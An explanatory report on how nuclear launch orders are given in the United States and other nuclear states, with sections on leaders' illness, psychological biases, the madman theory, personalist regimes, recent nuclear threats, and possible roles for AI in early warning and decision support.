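# Nuclear War Risk from Unreliable Leaders and Automated Systems

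## How an order to use nuclear weapons is given

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In most of them, only a very small group can order the use of these weapons. In the United States, the president alone can, a power called sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the American rule to August 1945, when Harry Truman took charge of further atomic bombings after playing little part in the order that destroyed Hiroshima. NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper, put the rule in writing, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it to Congress in 2024. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

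The order depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people used to monitor nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades and has to meet an "always/never" requirement: a presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. Every extra lock or check that helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use can delay a presidential order or make it less likely to get through, and neither demand includes a check on whether a genuine order is wise.

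### From a sensor to a launch

If Russia fired land-based intercontinental missiles at the United States, they would take about 30 minutes to arrive. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public account of what would follow, minute by minute. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who spent his later career studying nuclear command. His account is one expert's reconstruction, and much of the official procedure remains secret.

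About a minute after launch, American infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. The data go immediately to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By the fourth minute, the early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must rate their confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America as none, medium or high. Their rating depends partly on context. Knight-Boyle notes that a call to the president is more likely if other intelligence supports the assessment, and especially if the United States is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker.

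If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that progressively more senior people normally join the conference until somebody asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip those stages. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that in some exercises and real missile alerts, none of the advisers joined the call, which left the president with only the head of STRATCOM.

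That commander spends about a minute, the tenth, explaining the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly how many Russian civilians would die. The commander then makes a recommendation. Ground radars begin to detect the missiles at around the same time. They are an important check on the satellites because they work on a different physical principle, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. But the radar reports arrive between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while the president is already deliberating, and the president may decide before the radars have confirmed an attack.

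Blair estimates that the president has until about the seventeenth minute to decide. The options are in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. Planners at STRATCOM prepare them years ahead from presidential guidance, and lawyers review them against the law of armed conflict. Jimmy Carter found the original list too dense to use in a hurry, and a simplified version is in a "black book". The president can also wait, or ask for a new option if there is time to design one. Once the participants start discussing nuclear strikes, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference led by an officer at the Pentagon command center.

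After the president names an option, the Pentagon war room asks for proof of identity. The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which takes seconds. Between the eighteenth and twentieth minutes, the war room sends the launch order directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews. The message is about half the length of a tweet and gives the war plan, the time to fire, the codes that unlock the weapons, and other codes that the crews check against sealed ones they hold. By the twenty-second minute, the missile crews have finished their checks and sent the launch signals. Their missiles, which nobody can call back, leave the silos over the next five minutes, just before the first Russian warheads arrive. Submarines start firing some ten minutes later, and bombers reach their release points after eight to twelve hours.

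Analysts disagree about how much of this time the president would have to decide. Blair's timeline allows roughly seven minutes, with interruptions. His earlier article describes a harder case, with a 30-second briefing and six minutes or less for the decision. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes, while Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, estimates two to three minutes at best. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how long warning teams take to rule out a false alarm and how late the order can go out. No president has had to complete the sequence, so none of these estimates has been tested in practice.

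A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. There is no comparable public timeline for that case, but Blair's figures allow an illustrative estimate. The first confidence report takes four minutes. After the president chooses, it takes five minutes for the first missile to leave its silo and ten for the last. That leaves six minutes for notification, briefing and decision if only the first missiles are to escape, and one minute if all of them are. In the sequence for a land-based attack, the same steps take 13 minutes. If crews are faster, as Blair's 2018 article assumes, and launch all 400 silo missiles in under five minutes, about six minutes remain in either case. Stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection, leaving no warning to act on.

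### Why the clock exists

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Because silos are fixed and Russia knows where they are, a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Official and academic sources use terms for this policy inconsistently. Lewis calls it "launch under attack", whereas Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reserves that term for a launch after the first detonations. Hays adds that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the whole attack had landed.

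Defenders of the present posture argue from the president's freedom to wait. In the Congressional Research Service's account of their case, a president with both prompt and delayed options can choose the one that fits the situation, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. Critics answer that the procedure itself pushes the president towards firing. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, told Blair's readers that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, but that the military never accepted this at the operational level and built a system that drove the president towards launching. Blair calls this pressure "jamming" and wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured it. Outsiders cannot check that claim because the exercises are secret, but it fits the timeline, in which the same person briefs the president and recommends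 a response.

A second objection is that the hurry no longer serves a purpose. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence does not depend on the silos, because most American nuclear weapons are now on submarines at sea, which a surprise attack cannot destroy. The argument is strong as far as the weapons are concerned, since the submarines give the United States the ability to retaliate after an attack, known as a second-strike capability. But their crews would still need an order, and the people and communication links that would send it are vulnerable. Blair, who wanted to abolish launch on warning, acknowledged this problem and proposed using the first minutes to move the president to a command post that could survive.

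### When the president starts the process

The cases described so far all begin with a warning. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The second kind covers first use, the use of a nuclear weapon before an opponent has used one. The United States has never ruled out first use, and the law of armed conflict is the only legal barrier to it.

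When the president considers using nuclear weapons first, there is no satellite warning and no incoming warhead to set a deadline. The president can open the conference at any hour through the aide who carries the football. Blair expects the president to consult closely with the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and senior generals, perhaps over weeks of planning and rising alert levels, but nothing requires this. Once the president decides, the procedure is the same as in retaliation, with the same card, war room and short message to the crews. Officers may question an order or refuse one they judge illegal, but the war room sends it straight to the crews, and the generals receive it at the same moment.

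The main difference between retaliation and first use is therefore time. A president considering first use has time to get a second opinion but can decline it, whereas in a retaliation the lack of time justifies going without one. An order given without a prior alert might also be held up lower in the chain of command. Blair wrote that submarines that had not been alerted would surface to confirm such an order. Hays states that American submarines do not surface to receive launch orders, since this would give away their position. Both may be right, because receiving an order is different from confirming it, but the public record does not settle the question.

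### Who decides in other countries

The French president and the British prime minister each have authority much like the American president's. Each British prime minister also writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. Russia's published deterrence policy reserves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly also have command briefcases, and it is unclear whether the president's order can go through without them. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to pass on launch authority if the leadership is dead.

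India and Pakistan formally assign the decision to committees. India's 2003 doctrine gives it to a political council led by the prime minister. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also led by the prime minister, includes ministers and service chiefs, though most outside analysts think the army has the final say. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the nuclear forces, and no public document explains whether the chairman could act without the other members. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un all the decisive powers. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes no procedure for ordering their use.

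These are formal rules, and for most of the nine nuclear-armed states they are nearly all that outsiders know about the procedure. The United States looks like the extreme case partly because its procedure is the best documented. A committee whose members owe their posts to its chairman may restrain him no more than an American cabinet restrains a president.

### Four routes to nuclear war

A nuclear war could start in several ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

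Deliberate war begins when a leader decides to use nuclear weapons, for example to halt an enemy's advance in a conventional war that the leader's country is losing. Inadvertent war begins when one side takes a step that it does not expect to provoke a nuclear response. It might destroy a satellite that carries both ordinary and nuclear communications, for example, and the other side might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental war begins with an equipment or warning error, such as a false alarm that persuades a president to retaliate against an attack that never happened. Unauthorised war begins without an order from anyone entitled to give one, for instance if a crew or a network intruder got around the codes.

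These categories overlap, and some writers count a launch on a false alarm as inadvertent. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one, a case that nearly fits two categories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* says a miscalculated launch is arguably more likely today than a massive attack by another nuclear power. The codes and locks guard mostly against unauthorised use. An order from a drunk, deluded or badly advised president is still authorised, and if the codes match, the system will carry it out as designed.

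### The weapons available

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), released by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with its yearbook in June, finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power. In January 2026 the world had about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, according to yearbook figures reported in The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*. The timeline above applies most directly to the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that were at the highest readiness on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these belonged to Russia or the United States, according to osna.fm's *Nuclear Arms Build-Up Raises Global Risks, Says Peace Institute SIPRI*. SIPRI also thinks China and India may now occasionally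 keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, 12 in India's case.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. They paused on-site inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying the data and notifications the treaty required. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but such an informal promise would not restore inspections. No successor treaty is publicly known to be in force.

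### Where a leader, an adviser and an AI system enter

Software has been part of early warning since the 1950s, and newer AI could be used at several more points. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire said AI might detect an attack sooner, merge reports from many sensors, or recommend options by working out which targets no longer matter. Both want the first decision to use a nuclear weapon to stay with a human. Hays adds that AI could check authentication messages for anomalies, and warns that false or poisoned data could spread through the same tools. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this is already in service. STRATCOM's commander told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions.

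The table follows the land-based case. Its last column lists possible uses, which the United States has not necessarily adopted.

| Stage, in minutes after the Russian launch | Leader | Advisers and officers | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, years before | Issues guidance | Choose targets, draft and review options | Could propose targets and test plans |
| Detection and assessment, 0–4 | Absent | Rate their confidence in the warning | Could merge sensor data and flag false signals |
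| Notification and briefing, 4–10 | Joins the conference | Describe the threat and recommend a response | Could summarise the evidence and rank options |
| Deliberation, 10–17 | Chooses an option or waits | Advise if the president asks | Could predict outcomes or draft new options |
| Authentication and transmission, 17–20 | Names the option and reads the code | Check the code and send the order | Could look for anomalies in the messages |
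| Firing, 20–27 | Cannot recall the missiles | Crews verify the order and launch | No publicly known role in American launch crews' work |

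## How a leader's health, temperament and regime affect nuclear decisions

An American president ordering a nuclear strike reads a code to the war room to prove their identity, but no step in the procedure checks whether they are sober, fully awake or able to follow a one-minute briefing. Outsiders know of no such check in the other eight nuclear-armed states. Illness, temperament and a regime in which nobody is left to object can each make a leader unreliable. Temperament here means how a leader judges risk and reacts to fear, anger or humiliation. The evidence on these factors is uneven. Historians have plenty of material on leaders' illnesses, though much of it surfaced decades later. Psychologists study temperament through experiments on members of the public and expert opinions about leaders, and political scientists study regimes through statistics on conflicts in which nobody used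 a nuclear weapon.

### Illness in office

*The Frequently Impaired Health of Leaders of Nuclear Weapon States* (Wilson, Thomson and Boyd, 2025) uses biographical data to list the health conditions of 51 dead leaders from the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight of them died in office from a chronic disease, including five from heart attacks or strokes. These eight averaged 3.9 recorded conditions each, and one had ten. Another 15 left office alive, with ill health a confirmed or possible reason. They averaged 2.9 conditions each, including severe strokes, severe depression, likely personality disorders and problems with alcohol or drugs. The researchers judged that illness had plausibly impaired the performance of all 15.

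The study's percentages use different denominators. The eight deaths are 17 percent of 47 leaders, the 15 departures are 38 percent of the 39 who remain after subtracting those eight, and the two groups together are 45 percent of all 51. The four leaders missing from the 47 may be those who died violently in office (John F. Kennedy, Indira Gandhi, Zia ul-Haq and Yitzhak Rabin), though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

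The 45 percent includes both leaders whom the researchers judged to have been probably impaired and leaders who died of disease in office. The second group can include leaders who were never impaired, such as a prime minister who works normally until a sudden heart attack. The first group contains 15 of the 51 leaders, or 29 percent. That figure may be too low, because some of the eight leaders in the second group were probably impaired before they died, and because Kennedy is in neither group. According to the University of Otago, where Wilson works, Kennedy's performance in 1961 and 1962 probably suffered from Addison's disease, back pain and his use of steroids and amphetamines.

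Biographical data have other limits. The study has no comparison group, and most people in their sixties and seventies have a few diagnoses. It covers only leaders who have died, so it leans towards the Cold War and the medicine of that time. Biographers also know far more about American presidents than about Chinese or North Korean leaders. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) add in *Mental incapacity in high office* that psychiatric information about politicians has usually emerged late, unofficially or without corroboration, and that a psychiatric disorder does not in itself prevent effective leadership.

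A list of leaders' diagnoses cannot show that an illness changed a decision. Wilson thinks that Nikita Khrushchev's poor mental health probably helped to trigger the Berlin and Cuban crises. But Khrushchev had other reasons to act, including the flight of East Germans to the West through Berlin and the American missiles in Turkey.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the British prime minister's office asked for a telephone call with Richard Nixon. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his deputy that Nixon had been drinking and was in no condition to take it, according to a transcript made by Kissinger's own office. Two weeks later, the Soviet leadership hinted that it might send troops to the region. Kissinger and a handful of other officials met late at night and, as a signal to Moscow, raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including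 the nuclear forces. Nixon was in his private quarters, and his chief of staff did not bring him to the meeting. Historians still disagree about Nixon's condition that night, but they agree that he was absent when the officials sent this signal in his name. The following year, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was worried enough to give commanders private instructions about unusual orders.

French president François Mitterrand, who could order the use of nuclear weapons alone, hid his prostate cancer from the public for more than a decade. In late 1994 his doctor concluded that he could no longer carry out his duties, but Mitterrand stayed in office until his term ended in May 1995. The public learned of the doctor's conclusion only after Mitterrand's death, from a book that a French court then banned.

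In most of these cases illness took the leader away from decisions. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, was so depressed that he spent his last year in office isolated at home, and a later prime minister, Ariel Sharon, fell into a coma after a stroke. Such withdrawal is less dramatic than a deluded order to attack and more common in the record, but it is still dangerous. Someone has to answer when the warning centers call, and a US president who cannot follow the briefing uses up part of the limited time for a decision. Power also passes informally to aides who were neither elected nor legally designated to hold it.

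### How people judge nuclear choices

Most psychological research on nuclear decisions concerns biases that healthy people share. The political scientist Rose McDermott wrote in *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that most people have these biases most of the time. She and the psychologist Paul Slovic have described several that could affect a decision to launch.

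The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a choice by the feeling it arouses. A leader furious after an attack may see a nuclear strike as both more useful and less risky than a calm analyst would, because anger influences both estimates. Psychic numbing is the fading of concern as the number of victims rises. People can be moved by one identifiable victim yet barely notice the difference between one million and two million deaths. The prominence effect is the tendency, when two goals conflict, to choose by the one that is easiest to defend and give the other almost no weight. A leader who sincerely values foreign lives may therefore still decide as if only national security counted.

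Moral conviction can remove any remaining hesitation. Slovic (2023) uses the term "virtuous violence" for harm that its perpetrators believe is right, because they see their own cause as good and the victims as deserving punishment. The idea fits the results of national surveys of Americans in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (Slovic, Mertz and colleagues, 2020). People who supported using a nuclear weapon against enemy civilians, in the hope of ending a ground war that threatened American troops, were also more likely to support punitive policies at home such as the death penalty.

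Later experiments tested how the framing of a choice changes people's answers. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 3,000 Americans about nuclear strikes in a hypothetical war. The number of American troops expected to die ranged from 100 to 40,000 across versions of the scenario. Support for a nuclear strike rose steadily with the projected losses, even among people who opposed nuclear weapons. A strike that people found appalling on its own also became more acceptable when presented beside a worse one, a pattern marketing researchers call the decoy effect. Both tendencies were strongest among participants with punitive attitudes.

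The comparison result is relevant to American presidents because they choose from options prepared in advance, in the black book. If those options include an all-out attack, a "limited" strike with hundreds of thousands of deaths may look like the moderate choice. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not involve presidents or real war plans. The participants had no advisers, no responsibility for the outcome and nothing at stake. Holding office might make a person more careful or more confident in their own judgement, and the survey cannot show which.

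McDermott's *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) focuses on errors of confidence. Overconfidence is trusting one's judgement more than its record justifies. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long one's own plan will take and how much can go wrong. The illusion of validity is feeling certain because the evidence forms a neat story, even when the evidence is poor. Together with the prominence effect, these errors could lead a government to believe that a limited nuclear strike would end a war on schedule. Her argument casts doubt on much of deterrence theory, which assumes that each side can predict how the other will weigh potential losses.

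In May 2026, three months into the American war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) applied this research to a sitting president in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. They argued that Donald Trump exhibits many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger an unwise use of nuclear weapons, and that the war should alert responsible officials to the danger. In a passage quoted by interfluidity, they describe violence that comes to feel righteous because the people committing it believe they are protecting their own side and ending chaos. Three years earlier, Slovic had made a similar case about Vladimir Putin. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, he believed that Putin's personal goals could stop him from considering mass casualties, and that the United States and its allies should plan for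 that possibility.

Both applications are weaker than the research behind them. If nearly everyone is prone to psychic numbing and the prominence effect, evidence that these exist does not show that one president is more dangerous than another. That conclusion requires judging a man's character from his public conduct, which two experts can do more skilfully than most people but cannot test. The general findings better support criticism of sole authority itself, since they apply to whoever holds the office.

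### Rating dead leaders

In *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025), Smith, Graña and colleagues tried to measure the temperament of Cold War leaders directly. They asked 149 subject experts to rate 13 leaders who were central to the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 or the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The experts gave 155 ratings, about 12 per leader, using a 33-item scale of psychopathic traits that non-clinicians can apply and that does not provide a diagnosis.

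The higher-scoring leaders came from different political systems and stood out for dominance, behavioural traits and traits concerning how they saw themselves. Their average scores in these areas were between about 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Another similar panel would probably have produced much the same averages, but averaging a dozen opinions makes scores look stable even when individual raters disagree. Experts who have read the same histories may also share the same mistakes, and these experts knew how each crisis ended, which may have affected their ratings.

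The researchers call the estimates preliminary. All three crises ended without nuclear use, so the scores cannot show whether leaders with more of these traits are more likely to order it. A dominant, fearless leader might take more risks, or might be less likely to panic at a false alarm. The study does establish that historians and other specialists can rate these traits consistently, which is a first step towards comparing the ratings with leaders' decisions.

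### Seeming mad on purpose

Some leaders have tried to gain leverage from a reputation for instability. According to the madman theory, an opponent can ignore a rational leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because the damage would far exceed what was at stake. The threat becomes believable if the opponent thinks the leader might not weigh the consequences at all. Nixon described the idea to his chief of staff. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert in the hope that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace, but no such concession followed.

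A little algebra shows where the theory can fail. Let *L* be what the target would lose if the threatened attack came, and *C* what it would lose by giving in. Let *p* be the chance of attack if it refuses and *q* the chance of attack if it gives in. Conceding makes sense only when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

A reputation for madness serves its purpose by raising *p*, the chance that the leader starts a war if the target refuses to concede. It may also raise *q*, the chance that the leader starts one even if the target concedes, because someone willing to start a ruinous war over a small matter might do so either way. Suppose *p* rises from 5 to 30 percent and *q* from 1 to 26 percent. The difference is still 4 percentage points, so the target has no more reason to concede than before.

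To test the theory, the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders such as Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). She distinguished leaders who seem to reason badly about everything from those who seem to reason well in pursuit of one extreme aim. She found the second reputation more useful, which fits the algebra, because an opponent can hope to satisfy a leader who wants one thing. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), she used news reports to measure how widely leaders were seen as mad and compared this with their record in disputes. A reputation for madness tended to harm deterrence in general. In a crisis, it sometimes hurt the leader too, and it helped only under certain conditions.

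These tests are evidence against madness as a general strategy, but they rely on correlation. Journalists are more likely to call a leader crazy when he is already quarrelling with his neighbours, so the conflict may have partly caused the reputation. Leaders who fake instability also look like unstable leaders from outside, since the strategy depends on it.

### Regimes without restraint

A leader's temperament matters more when no one can overrule or remove him. In a personalist regime, a single ruler holds power and no party, army or court can effectively restrain him. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks used data on international disputes after 1945 to study how such rulers behave. She sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could punish the ruler and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. She found that personalist rulers started more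 conflicts than civilian regimes with a strong party leadership, which were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

Weeks attributes the difference partly to accountability and partly to selection. A ruler who can shoot or dismiss his colleagues need not fear them after a failed war. Such rulers have also often gained power by violence and may expect it to work abroad. Her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that personalist rulers were also more likely to lose the wars they started and less likely to be removed from office as a result.

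It is uncertain whether these findings apply to nuclear use, because Weeks's data concern conventional force and very few personalist rulers have had nuclear weapons. A ruler who cares mainly about his own survival may be especially unwilling to risk nuclear retaliation, even if he readily attacks weaker neighbours. But the same concern may lead him to use nuclear weapons when he thinks he is about to lose power. McDermott argues only that personalist rulers are freer to act on whatever biases they have, because institutions and public opinion restrain them less. Courts, elections and Congress constrain an American president in most things, but the formal rules for deciding to use nuclear weapons resemble those of a personalist regime.

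Personalist rulers also have reason to fear the people around them, which makes illness and succession dangerous. Joseph Stalin had a stroke at his country house in 1953, four years after the first Soviet nuclear test. *Tyrant's End* reports that some of the men who had been with him that night were at risk from him. Lavrentiy Beria, once head of the secret police, was falling from favour, and the CIA later concluded that Stalin would eventually have turned on Georgy Malenkov too. The article treats poisoning by one of the men as a serious possibility but does not prove it. Even if the stroke was natural, each man had more to fear from the others than from a delay in treatment.

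### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

The clearest case of a disputed nuclear command began on 18 August 1991, when a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next day they announced that he was too ill to govern. The plotters included the vice president, the head of the KGB and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. They cut Gorbachev's telephone lines, and David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase also lost their link to Moscow.

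The Soviet Union had three such briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. For about three days the lawful president could neither order nor forbid nuclear use, while one of the men who had imprisoned him still had part of the command system. It is unclear whether the other two holders could have launched anything. Authorisation passed down through the military, and public accounts disagree on how far the generals could have acted without the president's part of it.

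Nobody is known to have tried. The plotters wanted to preserve the Soviet state and had no reason to attack the United States. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed them, troops in Moscow would not fire on the crowds, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. The danger was that a false alarm might have reached Moscow during those days, or that units might have received contradictory orders from rival leaders. Locks and codes help little when two people can each claim to be the lawful authority, because having the code does not show which of them is entitled to use it.

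### Biden, Putin and Kim

According to a second release from the University of Otago, Joe Biden's aides hid his failing capacities by cutting back his press conferences, media appearances and meetings with members of Congress, until millions of people watched him struggle in the 2024 debate with Trump. Smith and Bhugra's article is more cautious, describing reports of concealment that led to an inquiry after he left office. Biden has rejected the claim that he was unfit. By Wilson's count, officials have withheld important health information from the public about at least nine American presidents.

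None of this is a diagnosis, and no evidence has emerged that Biden mishandled a nuclear matter. But he had sole authority to order a nuclear strike throughout, and the people best placed to notice a decline worked for him and depended on his staying in office. Kennedy's and Mitterrand's aides were in the same position. Smith and colleagues point out that concealment is even more likely in autocracies, so the absence of a similar scandal in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang is little evidence that leaders there are healthy.

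The evidence on Putin is a series of threats. Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* cites a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and 17 December 2024, or roughly one every eight days. Any such total depends on what counts as a threat, which could range from a former official's television remark to a change in the alert level of nuclear forces. In November 2024 Putin also approved a revised deterrence policy that widened the stated conditions for nuclear use.

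Some commentators think that Russia was bluffing when it made nuclear threats, and that Western governments denied Ukraine the help it needed to win by taking those threats seriously. Others think that too little caution could have led to nuclear war. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and Western governments eventually supplied many of the weapons they had at first withheld. This is consistent with either a bluff or a real threat to which Western governments responded slowly enough to stay below the threshold for nuclear use. A stable leader could also have made these threats, because frequent threats are an easy tool for a state whose conventional army is struggling.

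North Korea's 2022 law has a similar logic. It gives Kim Jong Un control of the weapons, allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership appears imminent, and calls for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* helps to explain why a dictator might want such a rule. Within a decade, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who had both ended their nuclear programmes, lost power and then their lives. For a dictator, threatening nuclear retaliation if he is killed may be a rational way to stay alive. But a false report of an attack on him could then start a nuclear war, and in a personalist regime an officer who doubts the report has strong reasons to keep quiet.

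### Trump's threats in the Iran war

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In early April Trump threatened to bomb Iran "back to the Stone Ages". According to New Lines Magazine's *The Last Temptation of Trump at the End of a Failed War*, strikes on civilian infrastructure followed within 48 hours and destroyed a major bridge. On Easter Sunday Trump promised to attack power plants and bridges unless Iran opened the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. The next day he said the entire country could be "taken out in one night". On the morning of 7 April he wrote, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again." That evening he announced a two-week ceasefire, conditional on Iran opening the strait, and said that Pakistan had asked him to hold off.

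None of these threats named nuclear weapons. The American Conservative's *Yes, Trump Might Use Nukes in Iran* argued that Trump might still have them in mind, because only they could obliterate a country as quickly as he promised. It recalled a 2016 interview in which he said that nuclear weapons "should be off the table" but that there might be a time to use them. American presidents of both parties have refused to rule out first use, so the second part of his answer was close to official policy, but the scale of his 2026 threats was less usual.

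Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the president's threats were hard to explain as a negotiating ploy. They see a greater risk of a presidential first strike than at any time since the Second World War, and want Congress to require consultation before one. This is a judgement about the president's state of mind, which his words alone cannot confirm. Outsiders could not have told whether the post of 7 April was a bluff or a plan, and neither could the Iranian government, which had just seen an earlier threat lead to air strikes.

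The episode is an ambiguous test of the madman theory. The ceasefire came within hours of the most extreme threat, so an admirer of the method could credit the threat. But Pakistani mediators brokered the deal, and American bombing had been under way for more than five weeks. Nobody outside the talks can separate the effect of the threats from that of the mediation or the bombing. *Trump’s Hyperbolic Annihilationist Rhetoric Comes With A Moral Cost* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Federalist, argued that the truce did not vindicate the threat in any case.

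The larger demands were less successful. The Nation (2026) reported that by 6 May Iran had still not agreed to hand over its estimated 970 pounds of highly enriched uranium or to give up enrichment for 20 years. The obstacle may have been *q* in the inequality above. American aircraft had attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so Iran's leaders had grounds to doubt that a concession would keep them safe.

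The conflict remained unsettled in the autumn. Before the midterm elections of 3 November, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump 'Doesn't Have the Capacity' To Grasp Ramifications of Nuclear War* reported that the administration had considered renewed strikes and was still sending forces to the region. It found no independently verified evidence that Trump had authorised a nuclear attack.

### Eighty years without nuclear use

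The main objection to these concerns is that no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. Sick, drunk, grieving and frightened leaders have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945, as have Stalin, Mao Zedong, Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un. If a leader's condition mattered as much as critics say, it should have led to nuclear use by now.

The historical record counts against the strongest claims about leaders' health and temperament. Leaders have been ill in office often enough that nuclear use would have occurred by now if illness regularly led to it. Frustration has not regularly led to it either. American leaders accepted stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and Soviet leaders withdrew from Afghanistan, all under considerable pressure and without using the nuclear weapons that might have changed the result.

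The record of 81 years without nuclear use is evidence against a high yearly risk, but it is compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. As an illustration, suppose that each year carries the same risk, independent of other years, which is certainly too simple. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 percent a year, 81 years without it would still happen 44 percent of the time. The yearly chance would have to reach about 3.6 percent before such a run became a one-in-20 event.

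The record is much thinner for impaired leaders, because the relevant trials are the crises in which an impaired leader had a real option to use nuclear weapons, not the 81 years without nuclear use. If there have been five such crises, even a 45 percent chance of nuclear use in each would leave about a one in 20 chance that none occurred. With ten crises, a 26 percent chance in each would give the same result. Nobody thinks the true risk is near this high, but the absence of nuclear use is only weak evidence that it is low.

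It is also unclear from the record why leaders have held back. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs calls Trump's remark that only his own morality and his own mind could stop him blunt but typical of nuclear decision-making, because the final constraint has always been that leaders kept their heads in a crisis. Fear of retaliation, a moral taboo, cautious advisers and luck would also explain 81 years without nuclear use, but they do not offer the same protection in future. Fear of retaliation works poorly against a leader who expects to die anyway, and it did not apply in the case of Iran, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

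If past restraint depended largely on advisers, the record of well-advised leaders is weak evidence about leaders who dismiss their experts or frighten them into silence. In October 1973 the officials around Nixon were experienced enough to manage a crisis without him, although they did so by raising the nuclear alert. In August 1991 several Soviet commanders declined to help the coup plotters. Both outcomes depended on who happened to hold the posts, because no rule guaranteed them.

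## What can stop or delay a leader's order

No American official can legally veto a president's nuclear order. Officials can still argue with the president, stall by asking questions, refuse an order they think is illegal, or try to remove the president from power. These checks matter most when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because in a retaliation officials would have only minutes to act and would probably fail.

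### Argument and delay

A president who called the Pentagon command center one night and asked for a nuclear strike would probably face questions. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked his own operations center why the president was calling, then considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. If they were not, he would have asked the president for more information before proceeding. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president needs many people's cooperation to carry out a strike, and that their questions would slow it down.

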